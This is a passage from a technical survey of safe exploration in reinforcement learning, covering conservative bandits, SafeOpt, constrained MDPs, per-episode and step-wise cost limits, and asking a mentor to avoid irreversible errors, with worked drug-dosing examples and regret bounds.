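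The budget can also allow a single disastrous act. Suppose the one-drug patient's treatment lasts 1,000 days and the learner accounts for everything the drug might do. The learner can still give the drug on day 901 and satisfy the constraint, because 900 untreated days earn 450, exactly 90% of the baseline's 1,000-day total. The destruction of the liver counts as a loss of 50 units of reward, the largest shortfall the constraint allows over 1,000 days.

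In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) require the expected reward of every episode to stay above a floor, so high reward in one episode can't offset low reward in another. Their algorithm, StepMix, builds a series of policies that each follow the baseline for a different number of steps and then switch to the optimistic policy for the rest of the episode. It finds the policy that switches earliest while a pessimistic estimate of its value is still above the floor. It then mixes in the policy that switches one step earlier, with as high a probability as the floor allows.

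The regret is the minimax rate plus an amount that does not grow with the number of episodes. If the baseline's value is $\Delta_0$ below the best and the floor is $\kappa$ below the baseline, this amount includes a term of order $H^3SA\Delta_0/\kappa^2$. The lower bound for the weaker, cumulative constraint is $H^3SA\Delta_0/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$. The ratio of the first expression to the second is $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$, which is 11 when $\Delta_0=1$ and $\kappa=0.1$, although Li and colleagues say that the two match up to a constant.

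A floor on each episode's expected reward still allows some episodes to go badly. Suppose each episode is one patient, the floor is 90% of the baseline, and a new treatment might never work. The learner can give each patient the new treatment with probability 10%, so about 10 patients in 100 receive it, the same as under the cumulative constraint. The per-episode floor only prevents the learner from giving it to many patients in a row. Li and colleagues suggest that a limit on every episode can keep a robot from any damage while it learns to walk, but a policy with a small chance of wrecking the robot satisfies the limit if its expected reward is high enough.

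Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, go further by requiring every action to have at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's expected reward. They give clinical trials as an example and argue that no individual patient would come to harm. But the limit is again on expected reward, so a treatment that meets it can still harm the patient who receives it.

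Under this rule, a learner in an ordinary bandit could never try a new arm, because its past observations give no information about that arm's mean. Moradipari and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the expected reward is a linear function of the action's features, such as the doses of several drugs. When no better action is certain to be acceptable, the learner plays the baseline with a small random change. The results of these slightly altered actions improve its estimates for all the others, and it needs only about $\log T$ such rounds.

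### Certifying what is nearby

A linear relationship is a strong assumption. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, assume only that similar actions have similar effects. Let $f(x)$ be the unknown average effect of action $x$. Every action the learner tries must have $f(x) \geq h$, where $h$ is a safety threshold, and the learner starts with a "seed", a set of one or more actions known to meet it. The effect may change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions. If $\ell(x)$ is the learner's lower confidence bound on $f(x)$, it can certify a neighbouring action $x'$ whenever

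$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \geq h,$$

where $d$ is the distance.

Suppose a dose is safe if its effect is at least 0.5, tests at 10 mg give a lower bound of 0.8 on the effect, and the effect changes by at most 0.1 per milligram. Every dose from 7 to 13 mg is then safe. If tests at 13 mg give a lower bound of 0.7, the safe range extends to 15 mg.

The SafeOpt algorithm derives its confidence bounds from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which values at nearby points are correlated. From the actions certified as safe, it selects those that might be the best and those whose results might certify more actions, then tries the most uncertain of them. It needs the second group because the best certified action may be far from the boundary of the certified set. A simpler rule that always tried the certified action with the highest upper bound sometimes got stuck, because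 nothing in the rule favored testing mediocre actions at the boundary.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action, and after a finite number of tests it finds an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can reach. The best action overall may be out of reach. If doses between 16 and 20 mg are harmful and 25 mg is ideal, SafeOpt starting from a dose below 16 mg stays below 16 mg and doesn't reach the ideal dose.

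Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on records of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, where a bad electrode setting is often painful, and on film ratings. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi* and recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. An optimistic algorithm with no safety rule recommended a film the user disliked, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, on its fourth try. Across all users, SafeOpt still made an unsafe recommendation very occasionally, as one might expect, since real ratings need not fit the model.

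### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can switch from any certified dose to any other, but a rover has to drive to each place it tests. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts the method to MDPs. The learner enters a new state only if results from nearby states certify it as safe, it is one move from the region already open to the learner, and a route through certified states leads back to that region. A gentle crater floor can pass the safety test and still be off limits because the rover could drive down into it but not climb out.

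The learner picks the most uncertain state that might help certify other states as safe, takes the shortest safe path to it, measures how safe it is and updates its safety estimates. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe state or gets stuck, and it eventually explores everything it could certify as safe from its starting point.

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had to estimate its probability of getting home, which meant solving a large optimization problem at every step. Turchetta and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every move has a single outcome, known in advance. Only the safety of the states is uncertain, so the learner can find a way back by searching a graph of the states. The method would not suit a rover that might skid, because the same move could then lead to different places.

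### Falling back on a prior policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, called the prior policy, and uses smoothness to learn how the environment responds to its actions. The learner operates in a constrained MDP, where it must maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode below a threshold $d$.

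Before taking an action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. If the sum is below $d$, it takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the prior policy. Ignoring discounting, suppose a car has a threshold of $d = 10$ and has incurred a cost of 4. It may take a fast line past an obstacle if the estimated further cost is 5, but not if it is 7. Because the test always includes the cost of falling back, the learner switches to the prior policy while doing so can still keep the total cost below the threshold.

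SOOPER explores optimistically in simulation, training its policy inside a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends as soon as the safety test would fail. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected from that point, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback wherever it can do better on its own. It also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, because better data there make the safety test less pessimistic.

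An earlier algorithm, ActSafe, first explores without regard to reward, to enlarge the set of policies it knows to be safe, and only then looks for a good one. Its guarantee covers the final policy, as a PAC guarantee does, and it may earn very little before that. Wendl and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ SOOPER satisfies the constraint in all $N$ episodes and has regret of order

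$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

compared with the best safe policy. $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment and itself grows with $N$. The regret is sublinear only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which restricts the theorem to very smooth environments.

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. SOOPER made 60 control decisions per second, and its prior policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while the measured cost stayed within the threshold throughout training. This version uses a group of neural networks as its model and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty, so the theorem applies only if that disagreement reliably indicates the model's errors. The method also needs resets. They leave learning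 from one unbroken run to future work, along with constraints that keep the learner out of particular states with high probability.

### What has to be right at the start

All these guarantees depend on assumptions that the learner does not check. If a hospital gives Conservative UCB a success rate of 30% for the standard treatment when the true rate is 40%, a new treatment that works for 35% of patients looks like an improvement. The learner will eventually give it to nearly everyone, although the constraint with $\alpha=0.1$ requires a success rate of at least 36%. Wu and colleagues have a version that estimates the baseline's mean from data, with about the same regret. This removes the risk of a misstated mean, but no version can determine whether the baseline was acceptable in the first place.

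SOOPER's prior policy must satisfy the constraint in every environment the learner initially considers possible, and the real environment must be among them. A simulator that leaves out an important effect, such as a wet track, could break this condition before learning begins. SafeOpt and the method of Turchetta and colleagues also need a seed that is actually safe.

Methods that certify neighbours also need a correct smoothness assumption. In the dose example, if the effect can change by 0.2 per milligram instead of 0.1, the true effect at 13 mg could be as low as 0.2, well below the threshold, but a learner that assumed 0.1 would have certified that dose. Setting $L$ very high avoids this error but lets the learner certify almost no new doses. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* describes a method that certifies actions from the Gaussian process alone, without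 $L$, an option that Sui and colleagues also mention. The designer must then choose a Gaussian process that correctly describes how quickly effects change, so the method still depends on a smoothness assumption.

Smoothness is a natural assumption for doses, slopes and steering angles. It doesn't help the doctor with two unrelated drugs, and it fails for a computer's command line, where a stray space in a command that deletes some of a folder's files can make it delete all of them.

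## Learning under safety constraints

The conservative algorithms measure safety as a shortfall in reward. This measure doesn't suit a treatment that cures more patients than the standard one but causes more serious side effects. The constrained MDP (CMDP), which SOOPER also uses, therefore gives every action in every state a cost as well as a reward. The best policy has the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most a threshold $\tau$. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own threshold. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

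### Solving a constrained problem

Suppose a strong drug cures 80% of patients and causes a serious side effect in 20%, while a mild drug cures 50% and causes the side effect in 5%. The hospital limits the expected side-effect rate to 10%. Giving everyone the strong drug exceeds the limit, and giving everyone the mild drug uses only half of it. The best policy gives each patient the strong drug with probability one third and the mild drug otherwise. The expected side-effect rate is 10%, and the expected cure rate is 60%.

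An unconstrained MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and a learner can find it by planning backwards from the last step, as UCBVI does. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) explain that both properties can fail once there is a constraint. The risk a policy can take in one state depends on the risk it takes in all the others, so the planner cannot choose actions for each state separately.

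Altman's solution is to choose how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ and taking action $a$. The problem is then

$$\max_q \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a) \leq \tau,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost. Further conditions ensure that some policy could produce these probabilities. They cannot be negative, and the chance of being in a state must equal the chance of arriving there from the step before. All of these expressions are linear in $q$, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $q_h(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $q_h(s,b)$ over all actions $b$. In the drug example there is one state, and the solution is ⅓ for the strong drug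 and ⅔ for the mild one.

### Regret and violation

Evaluating a learner that doesn't know the costs requires two scores. The first, regret, compares the learner's reward with that of the best policy that respects the limit, so a learner can have negative regret by breaking the limit. For example, giving the strong drug to 1,000 patients produces 800 cures, 200 more than the best permitted policy, so the regret is −200. The second, constraint violation, is the total amount by which the learner exceeds the limit. Here the excess is 10 percentage points per patient, for a total of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

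There are two ways to add up violations. Write $V_c^{\pi_k}$ for the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$, and $T$ for the number of episodes (in this section $T$ always counts episodes). The totals are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \big(V_c^{\pi_k} - \tau\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{T} \max\big\{0,\; V_c^{\pi_k} - \tau\big\}.$$

The first total subtracts the slack in cautious episodes from the excesses in unsafe ones, while the second adds up only the excesses. If a hospital gives every third patient the strong drug, which exceeds the limit by 10 percentage points, and gives the rest the mild one, which stays 5 points below it, the first total is zero after 900 patients because the slack from 600 patients cancels the excesses from the other 300. The second total is 30. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, call constraints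 soft if they allow this cancellation and hard if they don't. They consider cancellation unreasonable for most applications, since avoiding a car collision today does not undo yesterday's crash.

The second total is stricter, but it still measures expected cost, so randomizing evades it, just as it evaded the floor on each episode's expected reward. If each patient has a one in three chance of getting the strong drug, the hospital's violation is zero under both totals, yet on average it causes the same 90 side effects as the fixed rotation.

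### Optimism about costs

Efroni and colleagues adapted UCRL2 to CMDPs. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, is optimistic about costs as well as rewards, so it replaces each estimated cost with a lower confidence bound. This keeps the best permitted policy among the learner's options, as the regret proof requires.

The drawback is that the learner treats an untried action as harmless. If it gives everyone the strong drug and uses a 95% bound from Hoeffding's inequality, about 150 patients take the drug before the lower bound on its side-effect rate reaches 10%. By then the violation is 15. Efroni and colleagues proved that, in general, regret and violation both grow at most like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. Their bound counts only excesses over the limit.

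Efroni and colleagues also analysed two algorithms that need less computation and maximize reward minus a weight times cost. The weight rises after an episode over the limit and falls after one under it. In the drug example, the two drugs are equally good at a weight of 2, when one side effect cancels two cures. At any higher weight the learner gives everyone the mild drug, and at any lower weight the strong one. The weight can therefore hover around 2 while the learner switches back and forth, much like the hospital's rotation. For these algorithms, they could bound only the total that lets episodes under the limit cancel those over it, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. Later work proved stronger guarantees for related methods. According to Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Müller and colleagues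 obtained sublinear bounds without cancellation in 2024, and Stradi and colleagues reached the $\sqrt{T}$ rate in 2025.

### Pessimism about costs

To avoid violations altogether, a learner has to assume that any untried action has the highest possible cost, so at first it cannot try anything new. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a known policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the threshold $\tau$. The policy's safety margin is $d = \tau - c_0$, which is 5 points for the mild drug.

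OptPess-LP follows the known policy until a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost $c_0$ and the limit $\tau$. By then, slightly different policies also have pessimistic costs within the limit, and the learner picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all those that meet this condition. As the estimates improve, more policies meet it.

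The best permitted policy may fail the pessimistic test for a long time, so the usual proof that the optimistic prediction is at least as high as the best achievable reward no longer works. Liu and colleagues fix the proof by enlarging the reward bonus by a factor of about $H/d$, where $H$ is the episode length. Some mixture of the best policy and the known one always passes the test, and the larger bonus makes up for the reward lost by mixing. Regret is of order $\sqrt{T}/d$, plus a term of order $1/d^2$ for the initial wait.

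When the mild drug is the known policy, the learner must lower its upper bound on the drug's side-effect rate from 10% or more to 7.5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 2,400 patients at 95% confidence. If the drug's side-effect rate were 9% instead of 5%, the learner would need about 60,000 patients.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it stayed on the known policy for very long stretches. Their algorithm keeps the pessimism about costs and the enlarged reward bonus, and also uses the most favourable plausible transition probabilities. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of states. The cost estimate has to be pessimistic enough to cover the error from using favourable transitions, and Bura and colleagues proved that it is. A later version, DOPE+, improves the dependence on the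 episode length.

One test simulated a device that streams media. The learner had to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using a fast, expensive connection for at most half of the ten steps on average. Over 20 runs, OptCMDP had the lowest regret but far exceeded the limit. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded it, and DOPE's regret slowed to square-root growth while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. The safety constraint in this test limited bandwidth, so violating it in practice would only cost money.

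### Without a known safe policy

Stradi and colleagues cite a proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, even in a bandit, no learner can combine sublinear regret with zero violation unless it knows something about safety at the start. Without that knowledge, the weaker aim is to keep total violation below some constant, however long learning lasts.

Liu and colleagues keep the total violation bounded with a second algorithm, which is given an expected cost below the threshold that some policy achieves, but not the policy itself. The algorithm starts with a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as learning proceeds. However, their definition of bounded violation lets later costs below the threshold cancel earlier costs above it, so the stricter limit helps to offset violations made early in learning. CV-OPS, an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, keeps the total violation bounded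 without this cancellation. It first searches for a safe policy for a limited number of episodes, then uses the one it finds as its known safe policy.

The constant can be large. For CV-OPS it grows as $1/\rho^4$, where $\rho$ is the Slater margin, the largest margin by which any policy satisfies the constraint. In the drug example the mild drug is the safest option, so $\rho$ is 0.05 and $1/\rho^4$ is 160,000, before multiplying by other factors. A hospital could exceed its limit by the maximum amount for every patient it treats and still satisfy that bound.

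### Limits on each action

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) requires every action to stay within the limit. The hospital could not meet this requirement by choosing between drugs at random, so it could never use the strong drug. One of the paper's examples is an electricity company that must set prices without overloading the grid, even though it does not know how customers will respond. Both the loss and the safety limit depend linearly on the action, through the same unknown parameters. The learner never observes how close it came to the limit, so it infers this from the losses.

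Safe-LUCB first plays random actions from a small set that is safe whatever the parameters are. It then picks the most promising action among those that would be safe under every plausible value of the parameters. If the best safe action is strictly within the safety limit and the learner knows the margin, regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$. If that action lies exactly on the limit, the bound is of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

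The larger bound comes from a trade-off. A learner can never be sure that an action exactly on the limit is safe, so it must choose one slightly inside. After $m$ random rounds, its remaining uncertainty adds about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of regret to every later round. With $m = 10{,}000$ in a million rounds, the random phase and the later rounds each contribute about 10,000 to the total regret, and any other choice of $m$ makes one of these contributions larger. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that uses Thompson sampling, and its regret is of the same order in $T$ as it would be without the constraint. Thompson sampling's random draws also help enlarge the set of actions the learner knows to be safe.

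In 2021, Pacchiano and colleagues studied constrained bandits with a limit on the expected cost of a randomized choice. As Zuo and Stradi point out, the learner can then play actions that exceed the limit, as long as it plays them rarely enough. Under that rule, the hospital can again give the strong drug to a third of its patients. The algorithms for CMDPs follow the same convention.

### The rule that keeps every episode within its limit

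S-OPS, the algorithm that Stradi and colleagues designed for learners with a known safe policy, makes this convention explicit. In each episode it chooses a candidate policy optimistically, much as OptCMDP does, and then computes a pessimistic upper bound $w$ on the candidate's expected cost. If $w$ is at most $\tau$, the learner follows the candidate. Otherwise it draws lots before the episode begins and follows the known policy with probability

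$$\lambda = \frac{w-\tau}{w-c_0}.$$

The expected cost of the episode is then at most $\lambda c_0 + (1-\lambda)w$, which equals $\tau$. With several costs, the learner computes $\lambda$ for each one over its limit and uses the largest $\lambda$.

Suppose the hospital knows about the mild drug and has never used the strong one. At first the upper bound $w$ is 100%, so $\lambda$ is about 0.947 and one patient in 19 gets the strong drug. When $w$ has fallen to 30%, one patient in five gets it. If $w$ ever reached the true value of 20%, one in three would get it, which is the best permitted policy. Unlike OptPess-LP, the learner begins collecting data on the strong drug with the first patient.

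A patient who is randomly assigned the strong drug on the first day takes something that, as far as the hospital knows, might harm everyone who takes it. The episode still counts as safe because the patient was unlikely to be assigned that drug.

### How much the safety margin matters

The mixing rule also shows why a small margin is expensive. Rearranging it gives

$$\lambda d = (1-\lambda)(w-\tau).$$

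The learner follows the known policy with probability $\lambda$, so summing the left side over all episodes gives $d$ times the expected number of episodes it spends on that policy. The right side is large only when the learner is likely to run a candidate whose cost it may be overestimating, and each such run improves the estimate. The right side's total therefore grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and the learner spends about $\sqrt{T}/d$ episodes on the known policy. Stradi and colleagues had proved only a bound of $\sqrt{T}/d^2$ for S-OPS. Zuo and Stradi obtained the better bound in October 2026 by keeping the factor $1-\lambda$ in the analysis.

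A known policy can have a small margin even if much safer ones exist. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS, looks for a safer policy first. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest margin any policy could have, picks the policy that seems to attain it, and computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's actual margin. While the second estimate is less than half the first, it gathers data by mixing this policy with the known one under the rule above. Once it has a policy whose guaranteed margin is at least $\rho/2$, it runs S-OPS with that policy in place of the original. The regret is of order

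$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho},$$

up to logarithms and factors for the size of the problem, and with high probability every episode stays within its limits. The guarantee holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

The table compares the bounds for a million episodes, a known margin of 0.01 and a Slater margin of 0.5, leaving out constants, logarithms and problem size.

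| Algorithm | Regret | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S-OPS, original analysis | $\sqrt{T}/d^2$ | 10,000,000 |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE+ | $\sqrt{T}/d + 1/d^2$ | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, new analysis | $\sqrt{T}/d$ | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | $\sqrt{T}/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$ | 2,200 |

Zuo and Stradi also proved a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm that keeps every episode within its limits can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers Slater margins up to 1/8, so the numbers here only illustrate it. The second term comes from the start of learning. Suppose an untested treatment has an expected cost either 0.5 below the limit or 0.5 above it. To be safe in both cases, the learner can use it in only about 2% of episodes, because the known policy has 0.01 of slack to offset the possible excess. Telling the two cases apart takes about $1/\rho^2 = 4$ uses, and therefore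 about 200 episodes.

The first term comes from costs too close to the limit to judge. If the best treatment's cost is either exactly at the limit or 0.001 above it, a million episodes are barely enough to tell which. To be safe in both cases, the learner has to follow the safest policy in about 0.2% of episodes, or 2,000 of them, which is unnecessary if the cost is exactly at the limit.

The bounds match only in their dependence on $T$, $d$ and $\rho$. The lower bound uses problems with one decision per episode and three actions, whereas the upper bound also grows quickly with the number of states. For 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, Zuo and Stradi's bound on the length of the search for a safer policy is about 3 billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

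### Limits at every step

A limit on an episode's total cost lets a policy concentrate the cost at one step. Suppose an episode has ten steps and a total limit of 3. A policy with a cost of 1 at one step and 0.2 at each of the others has a total cost of 2.8, which is within the limit. Under a limit of 0.3 at every step, the same policy exceeds the limit by 0.7 at the step where its cost is 1.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) add up the amounts by which the learner exceeds the safety limit at each step it takes. They compare the learner with the best policy that has zero probability of entering an unsafe state. To match that policy, the learner must recognise both unsafe states and states from which it can no longer avoid one. For example, a car that is two seconds from a wall but needs three seconds to stop will crash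 whatever action it takes.

The learner finds unsafe states by working backwards from the last step, where a state is unsafe if its cost is above the limit. At each earlier step, a state is also unsafe if every action has some chance of leading to an unsafe state. The algorithm, SUCBVI, repeats this calculation in every episode with its current estimates. It treats states as safe until the data show otherwise, and it considers only transitions it has seen. The total violation is of order $\sqrt{SHT}$, and Xiong and colleagues proved that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly with the number of states and steps.

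In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (October 2026), Zuo, Stradi and colleagues extend this to costs that depend on the action as well as the state. They call the result of the backward calculation a "safe subgraph". The full graph has a node for every state at every step, and links from each action to all the states it can lead to. An action belongs to the safe subgraph if its expected cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to still has a safe action. Turchetta and colleagues kept their rover out of craters in a similar way, but here the learner doesn't know the links in advance.

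Their main observation is that safety can make learning easier. An action with unpredictable consequences makes rewards noisy, and noisy rewards take longer to learn from. If the limits exclude such actions, the learner can ignore that noise. Let $\mathrm{Var}^*$ be the largest variance in total reward of any safe policy. The regret of their algorithm, SVAE, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAHT\,\mathrm{Var}^*} + S\sqrt{AH^3\min\{T,\mathcal{C}\}} + S^2AH^2,$$

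up to logarithms, where $A$ is the number of actions. If no safe policy has any randomness in its total reward, the first term vanishes and regret grows only like a power of $\log T$.

$\mathcal{C}$ measures how hard it is to rule out the unsafe actions. An action whose expected cost is 0.1 above the limit adds $1/0.1^2 = 100$. An action may also be unsafe only because it sometimes leads to a dead end. If the dead end's only action is 0.1 above the limit and the learner lands there once in 1,000 tries, the action leading there adds 100,000. Zuo and colleagues proved that regret must grow with both $\mathrm{Var}^*$ and $\mathcal{C}$, although their lower bound for the $\mathcal{C}$ term is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $H\sqrt{S}$.

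Observed variance is useful for learning about rewards but can be misleading about costs, because an action with a rare, very high cost looks steady until that cost first occurs. SVAE therefore does not use observed variance to determine whether an action is safe.

SVAE doesn't need a known safe policy, but it doesn't guarantee zero violation. The learner discovers a dead end by entering it, usually more than once. The total violation is at most of order $H\sqrt{SAT} + S^2AH^2$. With $S = 20$ states, $A = 4$ actions, $H = 10$ steps per episode and $T = 10^6$ episodes, this expression is about 250,000. The maximum possible violation is 10 million, since each step can add at most 1.

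### Limits on the chance of a bad event

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) limits the probability that the learner enters an unsafe state before it reaches its goal. This is closer to what people usually mean by safety than a limit on total cost. It still fits the CMDP framework. If each action has a cost equal to its chance of leading directly into an unsafe state, then the expected total cost up to the first entry is the probability being limited. The linear program has two sets of visit frequencies, one for before the first entry and one for after.

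The theorem requires the goal to remain reachable from every unsafe state. Mazumdar and colleagues present this as the more realistic case, in which a robot strays into a forbidden area and comes back, or a patient has an adverse reaction and recovers. In their earlier work, entering an unsafe state ended the episode, and the next one began as usual.

The limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state applies to each episode separately. A learner can stay within a 1% limit in all of 1,000 episodes and still enter an unsafe state in about ten of them.

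### What "zero violation" means for a catastrophe

Liu and colleagues define zero violation as

$$\mathbb{P}\big(V_c^{\pi_k} \leq \tau \text{ for every episode } k\big) \geq 1-\delta.$$

Two of the conditions in these theorems are less restrictive than they look. The guarantee can fail with probability $\delta$, but a designer can lower $\delta$ from 5% to one in a billion and make Hoeffding's bounds at most about 2.6 times as wide. The learner also needs a policy it knows to be safe, and Stradi and colleagues argue that there is usually a "do-nothing" policy. That is often true where the danger comes from the learner's own actions, as when a hospital can decline to give an untested drug, but it is not true of a car on a motorway, which cannot simply stop.

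The limit on *expected* cost is a much bigger problem. Suppose the cost is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The hospital might want $\tau$ to be zero, but costs are never negative, so no policy would have a positive margin and the theorems would not apply. If the hospital accepts a risk of one in a million, zero violation still allows one death per million patients, and the Slater margin is at most one in a million. MA-OPS's bound of $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ then exceeds the number of patients until a trillion have been treated. A method designed for rare events could probably do better, since Zuo and Stradi's lower bound doesn't rule that out.

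All the CMDP algorithms described here also rely on resets, so a death adds at most 1 to the cost of its own episode and does not affect later episodes. Efroni and colleagues mention one exception, an algorithm by Zheng and Ratliff that stays within its cost limits with high probability over a single run without resets. The algorithm's regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps, and it requires known transition probabilities and an environment without traps.

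The learner estimates costs from observations, so it has no direct data on a catastrophe that has not yet happened. If a new drug has killed none of its first $n$ patients, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below about $3/n$. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about 3 million patients without a death. If the true risk were one in 100,000, the hospital would probably discover the danger through a death among the first 100,000 patients.

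## Avoiding irreversible errors by asking a mentor

In the two-drug problem, the learner has to guess which drug is the cure and can't undo a wrong guess. A colleague who knows which drug is the cure gives A in one environment and B in the other, so a learner that asks once has zero regret. The colleague's choice must depend on which drug is the cure, because a colleague who tossed a coin would do no better than the learner.

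A mentor is also called an advisor. A learner that let its mentor choose every action would be exactly as safe as the mentor, but it would need supervision forever. Researchers therefore usually aim to keep regret low while the share of steps on which the learner asks for help falls to zero.

### When to admit ignorance

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies when to ask in a simpler problem, where the learner only makes predictions. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it is shown the answer. It fails if it gives a single inaccurate answer, and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

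In one of their examples, the owner of a bar wants to predict whether a fight will break out. One patron always causes a fight unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there, and the owner doesn't know who they are. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit the evenings so far. If they all lead to the same prediction, it makes that prediction. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and observes the outcome, which eliminates at least one pair. It therefore outputs "I don't know" at most 379 times, although more than a million groups of patrons could turn up.

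A learner that refuses to guess can need a great many answers from its mentor. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when certain of 40 conditions all hold, and the learner doesn't know which ones matter. A learner that may guess finds out after at most 41 mistakes, but one that may not guess could need on the order of a million answers.

### Delegating when the hypotheses disagree

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar rule in MDPs with traps and no resets. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment responds to actions and also how the mentor behaves in every state. The algorithm divides time into intervals and works as follows:

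1. At the start of an interval, the learner draws a hypothesis from its posterior, as in posterior sampling, and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every surviving hypothesis. If so, the learner takes it.
3. If not, the learner delegates. The mentor acts, and the learner sees the action and its result.
4. The learner updates its posterior and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

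The check in step 2 tests for safety because Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap. Any action the mentor might take is therefore safe. In the two-drug problem, each drug fails the check under one of the two hypotheses, so the learner delegates, and the colleague's choice eliminates the wrong hypothesis.

Kosoy also assumes that in every state the mentor has a probability of more than $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The mentor can otherwise perform poorly. In a bandit, which has no traps, a mentor that picks arms at random meets both conditions if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and a learner that always delegated to it would have linear regret. Since the mentor might take the best action in every state, the learner can find that action and do better than the mentor, so the guarantee compares the learner with the best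 policy.

The learner discounts rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, so the rewards that matter lie roughly within the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, called the effective horizon. Regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For an effective horizon of a million steps, that means regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations, ignoring constants. Delegations are rare because the learner delegates only when its hypotheses leave some doubt about what the mentor might do. Each delegation therefore yields at least a minimum amount of information on average, and the number of hypotheses limits how much there is to learn.

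The list of hypotheses has to be finite and contain the true one. It also has to be short, because the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses $N$ as $N^{3/2}$. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the effective horizon reaches about a trillion steps.

The learner has to discard unlikely hypotheses, or it would keep delegating because of possibilities it had almost ruled out. But each time it discards one, there is a chance of up to $\eta$ that it discards the true hypothesis, and it may then judge a fatal action safe. With ten hypotheses and $\eta = 0.03$, the total chance of discarding the true one could be as high as 27%. The designer can set $\eta$ lower for a longer horizon, so that this risk goes to zero as the horizon grows.

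### Exploring through the mentor

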